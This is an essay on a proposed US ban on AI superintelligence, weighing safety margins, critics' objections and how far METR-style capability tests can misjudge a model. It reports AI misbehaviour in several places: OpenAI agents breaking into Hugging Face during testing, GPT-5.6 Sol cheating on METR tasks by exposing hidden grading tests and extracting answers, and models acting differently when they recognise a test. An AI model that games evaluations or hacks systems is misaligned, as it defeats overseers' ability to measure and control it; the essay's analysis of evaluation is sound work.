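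Anthony Aguirre, who proposed the ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, has suggested a rule along these lines that would let developers keep working on narrow tools, and on systems "significantly below the current frontier" in programming, hacking and autonomy. For anything more capable, developers would have to demonstrate "high assurance" of control to an independent authority. Both phrases set a margin without giving a number. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) recommends Aguirre's wording to the bill's sponsors. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, could accept a temporary pause and wants an AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. He prefers a standard that companies can meet, because it gives them a reason to do the safety work.

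### Why Ball rejects a ban

Ball accepts that dangerous AI is possible. He put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments do nothing. Neither figure deserves much trust. In his introduction to *Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's repost of the debate, host Nathan Labenz says Ball later wrote that he had made his figure up on the spot. Tegmark drew on a paper he wrote with three students, in which they calculated that one popular method of control would fail 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. We can infer little from that about other methods, or about whether anyone will build a system that needs them.

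Ball's main objection is that a law has to define superintelligence, and he thinks any definition will cover systems that people want. He imagines a model, perhaps by 2030, that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up science, and beats everyone at programming and legal reasoning. He sees nothing inherently dangerous about it. He expects a ban to forbid whatever is two generations ahead. When he spoke, that meant allowing GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7 because someone had decided it was too scary.

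He also thinks researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. A ban would therefore need an exempt group, and that group would have a monopoly. He worries more about tyranny than about losing a race to China.

Regulation also locks in the assumptions of the people who write it. Ball's example is the FDA, which tests drugs on large populations because its rules assume that a disease works much the same way in everyone. That approach works badly for treatments tailored to one patient, but it is hard to change because so many people now depend on the system. Ball also expects an AI regulator to attract people with aims other than safety. A board that had to consider job losses might block a safe model because it would replace workers.

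Ball would rather rely on lawsuits, but he concedes that they work poorly for rare disasters, since a pandemic could cost far more than any company owns. For such disasters, he favours rules at physical choke points, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such rules work for a pathogen because someone has to make it. The nearest equivalent choke point for an AI system that escapes its developers is the chip supply, which MIRI's draft treaty would control.

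### Outlawing useful systems to prevent one that doesn't exist

Reason argues that the American bill would criminalise AI that people already use. The traits listed in the bill include hacking and automating AI research, and its sponsors say in a press release reprinted by Orlando Advocate that today's models can do both. If they are right, the bill's threshold is already below the strongest systems on sale.

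A press release doesn't settle what a statute means. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar told reporters the bill targets recursive self-improvement without human input. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the company's research tasks that last two to four hours. A court might therefore decide that they don't yet automate research. Hacking is harder to dispute, because OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. So Reason is probably right about at least one trait, and the bill requires only one.

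The sponsors could reply that they meant to forbid systems that break into companies. But the same model may also draft a hospital's letters, and a ban on possessing it would end both uses. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, would instead punish the conduct by enforcing existing laws against hacking and fraud. That is a good answer for harms that courts can repair. For harms they can't repair, Tegmark argues by analogy that the law forbids him to start plutonium research in his lab, however careful he promises to be, and that nobody thinks the law should wait for an accident.

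That also answers the objection that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, since every preventive rule concerns something that hasn't happened. It is harder to say whether the systems just below superintelligence are more like plutonium or ordinary computers. The general-purpose model Ball imagines would hurt nobody by solving mathematics, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran on general-purpose models.

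Some of the overbreadth is only poor drafting. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10^25 operations during the bill's pause. Read literally, this would stop a company from training a dangerous behavior out of a model it had already released. A one-sentence exemption for repairs would fix that.

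According to Roll Call, Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for "medical breakthroughs". Tools like AlphaFold would still be allowed, since it took far less compute to train than either the bill's threshold or MIRI's ceiling, but Ball's general scientific assistant would not. The benefits a margin would sacrifice therefore depend largely on how much of AI's benefit needs general systems, and neither Casar nor Ball offers evidence about that.

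### Whether one margin calls for another

A critic could also object that the argument for one margin justifies another below it, without end. Suppose tests can understate a model's time horizon by up to a factor of four, so a government sets the trigger at 250 hours to protect the hypothetical line of 1,000. The same testing error makes it just as hard to be sure that a model is below 250. That seems to call for a second trigger at about 62 hours and a third at about 16, which would already outlaw the strongest public systems.

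The argument fails because the trigger limits a model's test result, while the line limits its true ability, which testers can only estimate. A model that scores 249 hours is below the trigger. Even if the test understated its ability by the maximum factor of four, its true horizon would be 996 hours, which is still below the line. The margin already covers the test's error, so a second margin is unnecessary.

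This assumes that the drafters know the factor of four. If they don't, they need an allowance for being wrong about it, then an allowance for that allowance, and so on. Such a series can still have a finite total. Suppose the four might be out by a factor of two, the two by a factor of about 1.4, and so on, with each correction the square root of the one before. However many corrections there are, together they never exceed

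4 × 4^(1/2) × 4^(1/4) × … = 4^2 = 16,

so the trigger never has to be lower than about 62 hours. The regress is endless only if each correction is as large as the last. In that case the testers know nothing about how accurate their tests are, and they couldn't justify any trigger.

A regulator could still bring the regress back by demanding too much certainty. In the earlier example based on Williamson's principle, each extra layer of knowledge the regulator demanded halved the longest horizon it could allow. But a regulator only needs the chance of approving a dangerous model to be below a single limit, so it can do without those layers.

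Developers might add a margin of their own. With a 20-year sentence for reckless violations, an executive whose team measured 200 hours might stop for fear that the government would measure 260. The effective limit would then be well below the legal one, and drafters who ignored this would ban more than they intended. The developers' margin is only one extra layer, though, and a government could shrink it by running the official test on request and letting companies rely on the result.

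The chain from automated research down to the ability to read code is a different problem because it concerns causes rather than measurement errors.

### Work that moves elsewhere

Raus expects China to ignore any ban, so companies like DeepSeek would keep improving while the United States stood still. Marcus calls a unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind".

The invented example shows how much of this is due to the margin. Suppose American companies reach the 100-hour trigger today, Chinese companies are six months behind, and horizons double every 3.6 months. American companies would reach the 1,000-hour line in about 12 months and Chinese companies in about 18. If the United States alone bans superintelligence, the world gets six more months, whether the American trigger is at 100 hours or 1,000. But with the lower trigger, Chinese companies would spend the last 12 of those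 18 months with better models than any American company could have. This matters for Raus's argument that the United States needs strong AI to defend its computers.

In an interview in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar answers that Chinese models train on American ones, so American rules combined with export controls would slow both countries. If Chinese horizons then doubled only every 7.2 months, Chinese companies would take about three years to reach the line. He gives no evidence that the slowdown would be nearly that large, but the mechanism is plausible, because Chinese companies can't train on American models that haven't been built.

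He also thinks domestic limits would help win a treaty, but his plan may make one less likely. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, which discusses similar proposals from Amodei, argues that the more China expects long-term restrictions on its AI, the less reason it has to make a deal. The American bill calls for both export controls and international agreements.

Tegmark doubts that China would build superintelligence in any case, because the Communist Party would never allow a company to make something that could overthrow it. He cites Elon Musk, who told him about warning Chinese officials of this in 2023 and said that China issued its first AI regulations within a month. Even if the story is accurate, it suggests only that Chinese leaders would stop short of superintelligence. They might still be willing to build everything up to it, including the systems a margin would forbid.

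Some people who take the danger seriously also hesitate over a ban by one country. Labenz signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* but concedes that a unilateral ban would carry real competitive risks. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the ban's sponsors without endorsing it, and had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, according to Roll Call. Displacement is mostly an argument for a treaty. It also gives a country that acts alone a reason to choose a smaller margin than a treaty would set, though some margin would still protect it from its own companies' mistakes.

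### Knowing in advance what is forbidden

A ban without a margin still has to specify what is forbidden. Tegmark would forbid outcomes, such as overthrowing the US government or making biological weapons for terrorists, which he says are easy to define. He says the *Statement on Superintelligence* is vague on purpose, and cites child pornography law as a precedent. Broad agreement that child pornography should be illegal came first, and it gave experts the political support to settle details such as the age limit.

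This is a reasonable defence of a campaign slogan, but a law that forbids only outcomes comes too late. A developer can't tell before training whether a model will overthrow a government, and an inspector can't check until the attempt has begun. In the meantime, the company's lawyers can argue that its model is not the kind that legislators had in mind. Even a ban on superintelligence alone therefore has to be triggered by thresholds or precursor abilities that both sides can check beforehand.

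A ban that lists specific things risks being evaded. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons listed particular guns and features, and limited new magazines to ten rounds. It also covered magazines that could be "readily" converted to hold more, much as the early summary of the American AI bill covered systems that could be "easily" modified. Gun owners could count rounds, so the limit gave them fair notice. But many of the listed features affected a rifle's appearance more than its power, and manufacturers sold similar rifles without them. Legislators could add a clause banning any other way to get the same result, but then nobody would know what the clause covered.

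A law could use both kinds of rule with different penalties. Breaking a numerical limit could be a crime, while under the catch-all clause officials could only order a developer to stop. *Reason* objects that the American bill would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. That is a serious problem when an executive has to guess what the law forbids, but a much smaller one when the company only has to count operations.

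Tegmark's approval scheme gives notice in another way, since a company without approval knows that it can't release its system. But the law would still have to define which systems need approval. He suggests any that "plausible experts think could cause harm", which might include nearly all of them. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. His reactor example fits this problem better than his drug example, because a company needs permission before it starts to build a reactor.

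### What a margin would cost

Ball says a regulator of the kind Tegmark wants would carry "an enormous cost" that nobody has shown to be justified. Raus says a ban would end all improvement of AI models. Tegmark says there is little to gain from getting superintelligence in three years if it could arrive safely in 20. None of them estimates the benefits that would be lost.

A defender of the margin would have to show that the expected harm it prevents outweighs the benefits people would forgo from systems between the trigger and the line. An opponent would have to show that those systems offer large benefits that people couldn't get from tools that would remain legal, and that the risk is small. The probabilities from the debate give a rough idea of how large the benefits would need to be.

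Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people alive, and a margin that delayed stronger AI for 20 years would remove the whole risk. If only lives count, the delay is worthwhile unless the stronger AI would have saved more people each year than the number in the last column.

| Chance of catastrophe | Whose figure | Expected deaths | Lives saved per year to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
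| 0.01% | Ball | 830,000 | 41,500 |
| 1% | Labenz's minimum | 83 million | 4.2 million |
| 90% | Tegmark | 7.5 billion | 370 million |

About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If Tegmark's figure is right, no medical benefit could justify going ahead. If Ball's is right, the stronger AI would have to prevent only about one death in 1,400 to justify it, which seems well within reach of a system that sped up medicine. If Labenz's is right, it would have to prevent about one in 14, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is likely.

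The table is too favourable to the margin in one respect. A ban without a margin would already remove part of the risk, so the margin deserves credit only for removing the risk that a developer would cross the line by mistake under such a ban. If that risk were a tenth of the total, every figure in the last column would fall tenfold. On Labenz's minimum, the stronger AI would then have to save only about 420,000 people a year to be worth the risk. How often developers would cross by mistake depends mainly on how far test results can be from what a model can really do.

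## How far a capability test can be from the truth

Chance and the testers' modelling choices can raise or lower a model's score. The elicitation gap can only lower it, because testers may fail to get a model to do something that others could get it to do. On the tasks a test covers, an honest score is therefore closer to the least a model can do than to the most, but a regulator who wants to keep models below a capability limit needs to know the most they can do.

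More tasks and more attempts reduce the noise in a score, but they don't narrow the elicitation gap, because a poor set-up will miss the same ability on every attempt.

### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

METR publishes its data and a good deal of criticism of its own methods, so the noise in its time horizons is easier to see than the noise in most scores. In early 2026 its collection had 228 tasks, ranging in length from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the average time taken by the professionals who succeed at it or, for some tasks, an expert's estimate. The AI system attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.

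METR next assumes that the chance of success, *p*, falls along an S-shaped curve as the human time for a task, *t*, rises. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March post on its modelling assumptions, and it simplifies to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since a task with *t* = *h* has a success rate of one half, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A program finds the *h* and β that best match the passes and failures. The 80% horizon on the same curve is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

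METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The same curve gives the model about a 7% chance of completing a 1,000-hour task, the limit in the hypothetical ban from earlier sections. That 7% is unreliable, because METR had no task longer than 30 hours to check it against. But a horizon is one point on a curve, so lawmakers who wrote one into a statute would have to choose the success rate as carefully as the number of hours.

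### How wide the intervals are

To find out how much an estimate depends on luck, METR randomly draws a new set of tasks from its original set, allowing repeats, and refits the curve. It does this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In January 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The top of that interval is 4.3 times the bottom, which is between seven and eight months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. On this test alone, Opus 4.5 could therefore have been about three months behind the central estimate or four months ahead of it.

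More money and effort can reduce this kind of noise. On METR's older collection of tasks, the top of the range for the same model was 4.4 times the central estimate. It fell to 2.3 times after METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

But models were improving faster than METR could add long tasks. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

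Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the lengths of the others. Timing one person on a 100-hour task, the trigger level in the invented example, means paying for two and a half weeks of skilled work, and an average requires timing several people.

METR's newest estimates use a different collection of tasks. According to Newsroom America, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. The 16-hour warning therefore applies to the older collection, and the work-week horizon that the press reported for GPT-6 Astra may be more reliable than the figure for Mythos Preview was. But if METR had to estimate how long most of the new tasks take people, errors in those estimates directly affect the horizon. Sayash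 Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tasks and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

A small number of tasks can also produce odd results well below the ceiling. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original collection, counts 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of those between one and two hours, give or take 15 points, but its 50% horizon came out at 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours and the curve was fitted to both results.

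### Choices that move the estimate

METR's estimates also depend on decisions unrelated to the model under test. When METR changed its collection of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, or 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

In March METR found that its program had mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% mark at a longer task. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 predates the correction, so it is probably somewhat high.

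The March post works through several more choices that reasonable people could make differently:

| Source of error | Effect on recent models' 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the collection happens to include | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out tasks that anyone can look up | Little change for most; Opus 4.6 down 40% |
| Noise in the human times | Down by about 30%, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

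Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures change the shape of the fitted curve. METR's formula treats success on a two-minute task as nearly certain, so a handful of such failures flattens the curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. A METR researcher tested this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. If a regulator relied on this number, a model could therefore become legal by getting better at easy tasks.

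Other curves partly avoid the problem. The one that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every model the same slope, and on that curve Opus 4.6 has a horizon of a little over eight hours. Understanding AI, a newsletter, pointed out that the 12-hour estimate was twice the one for GPT-5.2, released only two months before, but some of that apparent leap may come from the formula.

The human times are noisy as well. METR calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. This noise biases the longest times upward. A task that METR lists at 20 hours is more likely to be a 12-hour task that somebody did slowly than a 30-hour task that somebody did fast, because the collection has many more 12-hour tasks. When METR's researcher tried to remove the noise and left out the public tasks,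 the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published estimate and just above the 5-hour lower end of its interval. He warns against putting much weight on the adjusted figure, and a cruder check that capped every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

Nearly all of these corrections lower the estimates, so METR's published 50% time horizons for the strongest models of early 2026 were more likely too high than too low as measures of how those models performed in METR's set-up.

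There is much less agreement about the 80% horizon. METR's alternative curves as much as double it, while *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside analysis of the same data, concludes that the published figures are about ten times too high. Much of the dispute is over what an 80% horizon means. Two tasks that both take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. The outside analysis averages over easy and hard tasks, and the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Under that definition, the 70-minute figure for Opus 4.6 would fall to about seven minutes. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought", but a statute that required reliable performance would depend on it.

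### One model at 11, 71 and 270 hours

The widest disagreement so far concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested the model in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its preliminary submissions to expose the secret tests that would grade its work. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

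METR's estimate depends almost entirely on what it does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is plainly right. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and the attempt is no evidence of that. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although breaking into the marking system is a worrying ability in its own right. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

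If the trigger were 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under the first two treatments and illegal under the third. The interval in the middle row includes both the trigger and the 1,000-hour line, and its upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

METR said that none of the numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is sensible reasoning for experts, but a regulator should be warier of relying on the trend, because a ban most needs to catch a model that jumps well ahead of it.

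### What better software gets out of the same model

A model only produces text, so to work on a task it needs software that passes it the instructions, carries out the actions its text specifies and returns the results. METR calls this software a scaffold, and some testers call it a harness.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published both scores on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower score is from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and the higher is from its Provider Adapter harness.

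Both scores came from the same model on the same day, but the software differed in how it managed the model's context, which is the text the model can refer to while it works. The Provider Adapter harness used context-management features designed by OpenAI. In a long puzzle, a model has to keep track of what it has tried and what happened, so software that handles this record badly will presumably make a capable model score poorly.

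The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is fair for comparing companies. For a ban, the relevant number is 99.9%, since the model can reach it with software that already exists. A tester who had used only the neutral harness would have reported a score more than a third lower. Even 99.9% may understate the model's ability, because the benchmark is too easy for a model that gets nearly full marks.

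METR's results on software tasks look quite different. In February, METR (2026) checked whether its general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. One of them, ReAct, lets the model act, look at the result and act again. In another, Triframe, one copy of the model advises, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. METR compared both with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models.

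The commercial software did no better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resampled comparisons with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of them with GPT-5. The researcher then quadrupled the original budget of 8 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and the horizon barely changed. His explanation is that people normally check on these products as they work, whereas METR leaves the model alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

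He doesn't claim to have found the best possible set-up. He thinks small changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, could bring moderate improvements. Early results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so a tester who used the same scaffold for both would have underrated one of them.

Even a routine change of software can affect a test's result. When METR moved its tests from its own system to one built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, two of the five models it compared did significantly worse on the same tasks. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and that of GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0. METR had no reason to want this result and attributes it to the scaffold, including the wording of the prompts.

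People can also get better results from a model by running it many times and keeping the best answer. METR has not measured this directly, but its data on GPT-5 suggest how much it could help. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could recognise a correct answer and kept trying until one appeared would therefore succeed on up to two-thirds of these tasks instead of about half. On METR's curve, this is equivalent to multiplying the horizon by 2^(1/β), which is 2 if β is 1 and about 3 if β is 0.6. Recognising a correct answer is often easy in programming, where a test can confirm that the code works.

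*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Villalobos and colleagues, 2023) measures the gain from each technique as the increase in training compute that would have raised a model's score by the same amount. For most of the techniques it reviews, which include better prompts, tools and scaffolds, that increase was more than fivefold, and for some it was more than twentyfold. Developers have since built some of these techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into training, so the 2023 figures probably overstate the gains left for a tester to find today. A later section covers the gains people make with a model after its release.

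Further training is the largest omission from METR's procedure. Its staff use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, fix obvious faults, and then run the main test on the model as the developer supplied it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, which should reduce failures caused only by refusals. But a company with full access to its model, or a thief with a copy, could train it for the tasks in question, and METR's horizons do not measure how much that would improve its performance.

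A model may also perform differently when it recognises a test.

### Which error matters more near a legal limit

For the strongest models of mid-2026, noise was the bigger problem, since a test that returns 11, 71 or 270 hours can't establish which side of a threshold a model is on. Better collections of long tasks should reduce the noise. Suppose they shrink the interval to a factor of two in each direction, roughly what METR had for Opus 4.5.

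If a test's margin of error is a factor of two, a company whose model has a true horizon of 120 hours would have about a 30% chance of scoring under the 100-hour trigger by luck. If the company could commission three independent tests and submit only the lowest score, its chance would rise to about two in three. The law can address this by counting every result. If four independent teams tested the model and the regulator averaged their results on a logarithmic scale, the margin of error would shrink from a factor of two to about 1.4.

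If all four teams use set-ups that elicit only half of the model's true horizon, they will report about 60 hours, with an interval from 42 to 85. That whole interval is below the trigger, even though the model is above it. More tests like these would make the regulator more confident of the wrong answer. So once testers have enough long tasks, the elicitation gap becomes more dangerous near a limit than noise, because it always biases the result toward passing a model, whereas noise can push the result either way.

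Naam would object that tests overstate models' abilities more than they understate them, because benchmark tasks are tidy. He reports that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could finish 80% of the time inside the company grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, and that data from Google show a similar pattern. METR partly agrees. It has found that models do substantially worse when people judge all of their work than when a program checks the answer, and it compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project.

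If the line concerns real work, a 40-hour score may therefore overstate how close a model is to it. But Naam's figures come from agents as OpenAI's staff used them, with the tools and instructions they had at the time, so they are subject to an elicitation gap too. They are good evidence of what AI does for companies now, but weaker evidence of the most it could do, which is what a ban has to limit.

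Independent teams could narrow the disagreement if they wrote their own tasks and built their own scaffolds. If they all reran METR's collection, their results would share its peculiarities, since most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in it. A regulator could also pay a bonus to any team that legitimately got a higher score from a model than the others had. The difference between the first score and the best would then be a rough lower bound on the elicitation gap.

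This would need more testers than exist. METR takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and as of early September it had not published a time horizon for several recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR is also not fully independent. It submitted its report on GPT-5.6 Sol to OpenAI's communications and legal staff for approval. METR says the review was for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but also that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

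Testers could also retest old models. They would take one that scored, say, 100 hours in its first official test, apply every technique discovered in the following year, and record how much higher it scored. After a few dozen such retests, a regulator would know how far first scores usually fall short and how large the worst shortfalls are, which is most of the information needed to set a safety margin.

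Retesting old models with newer techniques is possible only if someone keeps the models. When METR revised its estimates in January, it covered only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A law could require developers to store a working copy of every model they submit for testing. The testers would also have to keep the original tasks secret and unchanged. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% between METR's two task collections, although nobody had found a better way to use the model. If the tasks and the techniques changed together, testers could not separate their effects.

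## How engineers and toxicologists set their margins

Retesting old models would show how much first scores tend to understate a model's abilities, but a regulator would still have to use that record to decide how far below the ban to set a limit. Engineers, toxicologists, fisheries scientists and nuclear physicists all set limits short of a danger, and each group has a method for calculating the margin. They mostly developed these methods separately. *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) found that engineers and toxicologists have similar problems with their margins, but found no sign that the two disciplines had ever discussed them. The methods also depend on different kinds of prior knowledge, only some of which AI researchers have.

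### Strength divided by load

An engineer's safety factor is the strength of a structure divided by the load it has to carry. A beam that breaks at 150 tonnes and never holds more than 100 has a factor of 1.5. According to *Safe Design* (2006), by the philosopher of technology Sven Ove Hansson, the term goes back at least to an 1858 manual by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. Hansson distinguishes a factor, which multiplies, like Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, from a margin in the narrow sense, which adds, like the minimum distance between two aircraft in flight.

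For large aircraft, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a factor of 1.5 on the limit load, the greatest load designers expect in service. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, reports that spacecraft designers have often used 1.4. Schmid, in a history written with George Muller for the US Air Force, gives a factor of 1.25 for missiles, which carry no crew.

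A single factor leaves out how much strength and load vary. Suppose the strength of a type of beam averages 150 and the load averages 100. Engineers combine the averages with the spreads (standard deviations) in a reliability index:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(spread of strength² + spread of load²)

If strength and load both follow bell curves, β determines the chance that the load exceeds the strength. With spreads of 15 and 10, β is 50/√325, or 2.77, and about 0.3% of beams fail. If the steel is less uniform and the spread of strength is 30, β drops to 50/√1,000, or 1.58, and about 6% fail. Both designs have a safety factor of 1.5, but the second fails about 20 times as often. To make the variable steel as safe as the uniform steel, the engineer would need a factor of nearly 1.9. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Methods in Geotechnical Engineering* (1995) raises the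 same objection to comparing factors for different ways one structure can fail.

Design codes partly fix this by starting from pessimistic values instead of averages. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, by Clausen and Cantwell, describes a version in which engineers typically take the strength that 95% of specimens exceed and the load that 95% of cases stay below, then divide the strength by one factor and multiply the load by another. The pessimistic load here is 116. Before any further factors are applied, the uniform steel narrowly passes with a pessimistic strength of 125, and the variable steel fails with 101.

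Engineers can do this because they can test things until they break. They pull steel samples apart to learn their average strength and how much it varies, and manufacturers load whole airframes in test rigs. US aviation rules also require flight measurements to confirm the calculated loads, unless the method of calculation has already proved reliable. Where a part's strength is uncertain, or the part is likely to deteriorate or vary in manufacture, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special factors of safety* requires the applicant to work out an additional factor for it. Engineers can also use a long record to correct their margins. According to the civil engineer Galambos, factors of safety evolved from past successes and failures as well as from research.

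For a ban on superintelligence, a model's true ability corresponds to the load, and the ability at which disaster becomes possible corresponds to the strength. Testers have some data on the load, since they can run a model thousands of times, and METR's intervals roughly estimate the spread. They have no data on the strength because nobody has seen a system do what a ban is meant to prevent. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to do it, or how much that level would differ between systems.

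### Dividing a harmless dose by a hundred

Because toxicologists can't give people a chemical until they fall ill, they test a range of doses on animals, find the highest dose that caused no observed harm, and divide it by a safety factor to set a limit for people. According to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, Arnold Lehman and O. Garth Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed dividing by 100 for food additives in 1954. If the highest dose with no observed harm in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 70 kilograms.

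The reasons given for the 100-fold safety margin changed after people had adopted it. According to Dourson and Stara (1983), its early defenders pointed out that people differ in sensitivity, that a few test animals represent an enormous population, that nobody knows exactly how much of an additive people eat, and that chemicals in the diet might reinforce one another. By the early 1980s, several toxicologists were explaining the 100 as 10 × 10, with one ten for differences between animals and people and the other for differences among people. This explanation leaves out unknown intake and interacting chemicals, but the total stayed at 100. I suspect that people chose the number because it was convenient and explained it afterward.

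The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned the tens into a formula for what it calls a reference dose:

reference dose = highest dose with no observed harm / (U_A × U_H × U_S × U_D × M)

U_A covers the step from animals to people and U_H covers the differences among people. Each is usually 10. U_S applies when the study was short but people will be exposed for years. U_D applies when studies are missing, and M is a correction that experts can add. Clausen and Cantwell give values of up to 100 for U_D and usually less than 10 for M. If every dose in the study did some harm, toxicologists start from the lowest one and divide by another ten. Multiplied together, the defaults quickly reach 1,000 or even 10,000. In a 2002 review, an EPA panel repeatedly debated whether ten was the right default, according to *the RfD and the uncertainty-factor tower*, a set of notes.

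Multiplying the default factors probably gives a larger margin than the toxicologist intends. Suppose a factor of ten covers the difference between animals and people for 95% of chemicals, another factor of ten covers the differences among people for 95%, and the two errors are unrelated. If a typical chemical needs no correction, a combined factor of 26 would cover 95% of chemicals, and a factor of 100 would cover 99%. With three such factors, 54 would cover 95%, but multiplying the defaults gives 1,000.

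It is harder to check whether each factor of ten is right. A direct test would compare the harmful dose in animals with the harmful dose in people for many chemicals, and researchers can't ethically collect the human data. Clausen and Cantwell add that better data don't always justify a smaller factor, because a study might show that people are far more sensitive than rats. Thalidomide, for example, harmed human embryos at doses that left rats largely unaffected.

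Schenk (2010) studied a European committee that recommends workplace exposure limits. The committee stated a safety factor for some limits, while for others the margin had to be worked out from the data. The stated factors were on average 2.1 times as large as the unstated margins. Schenk had not expected the average margin for irritation to be similar to the average for more serious effects, but it was. Chemicals with fewer publications got slightly larger margins, but the committee's own remarks on whether the data were sufficient made no difference. The gap between stated and unstated margins suggests that experts choose a more cautious factor when they have to write it down, though it doesn't show which margins were correct. This is a reason for the EU's AI code to ask companies for a number rather than an "appropriate" margin.

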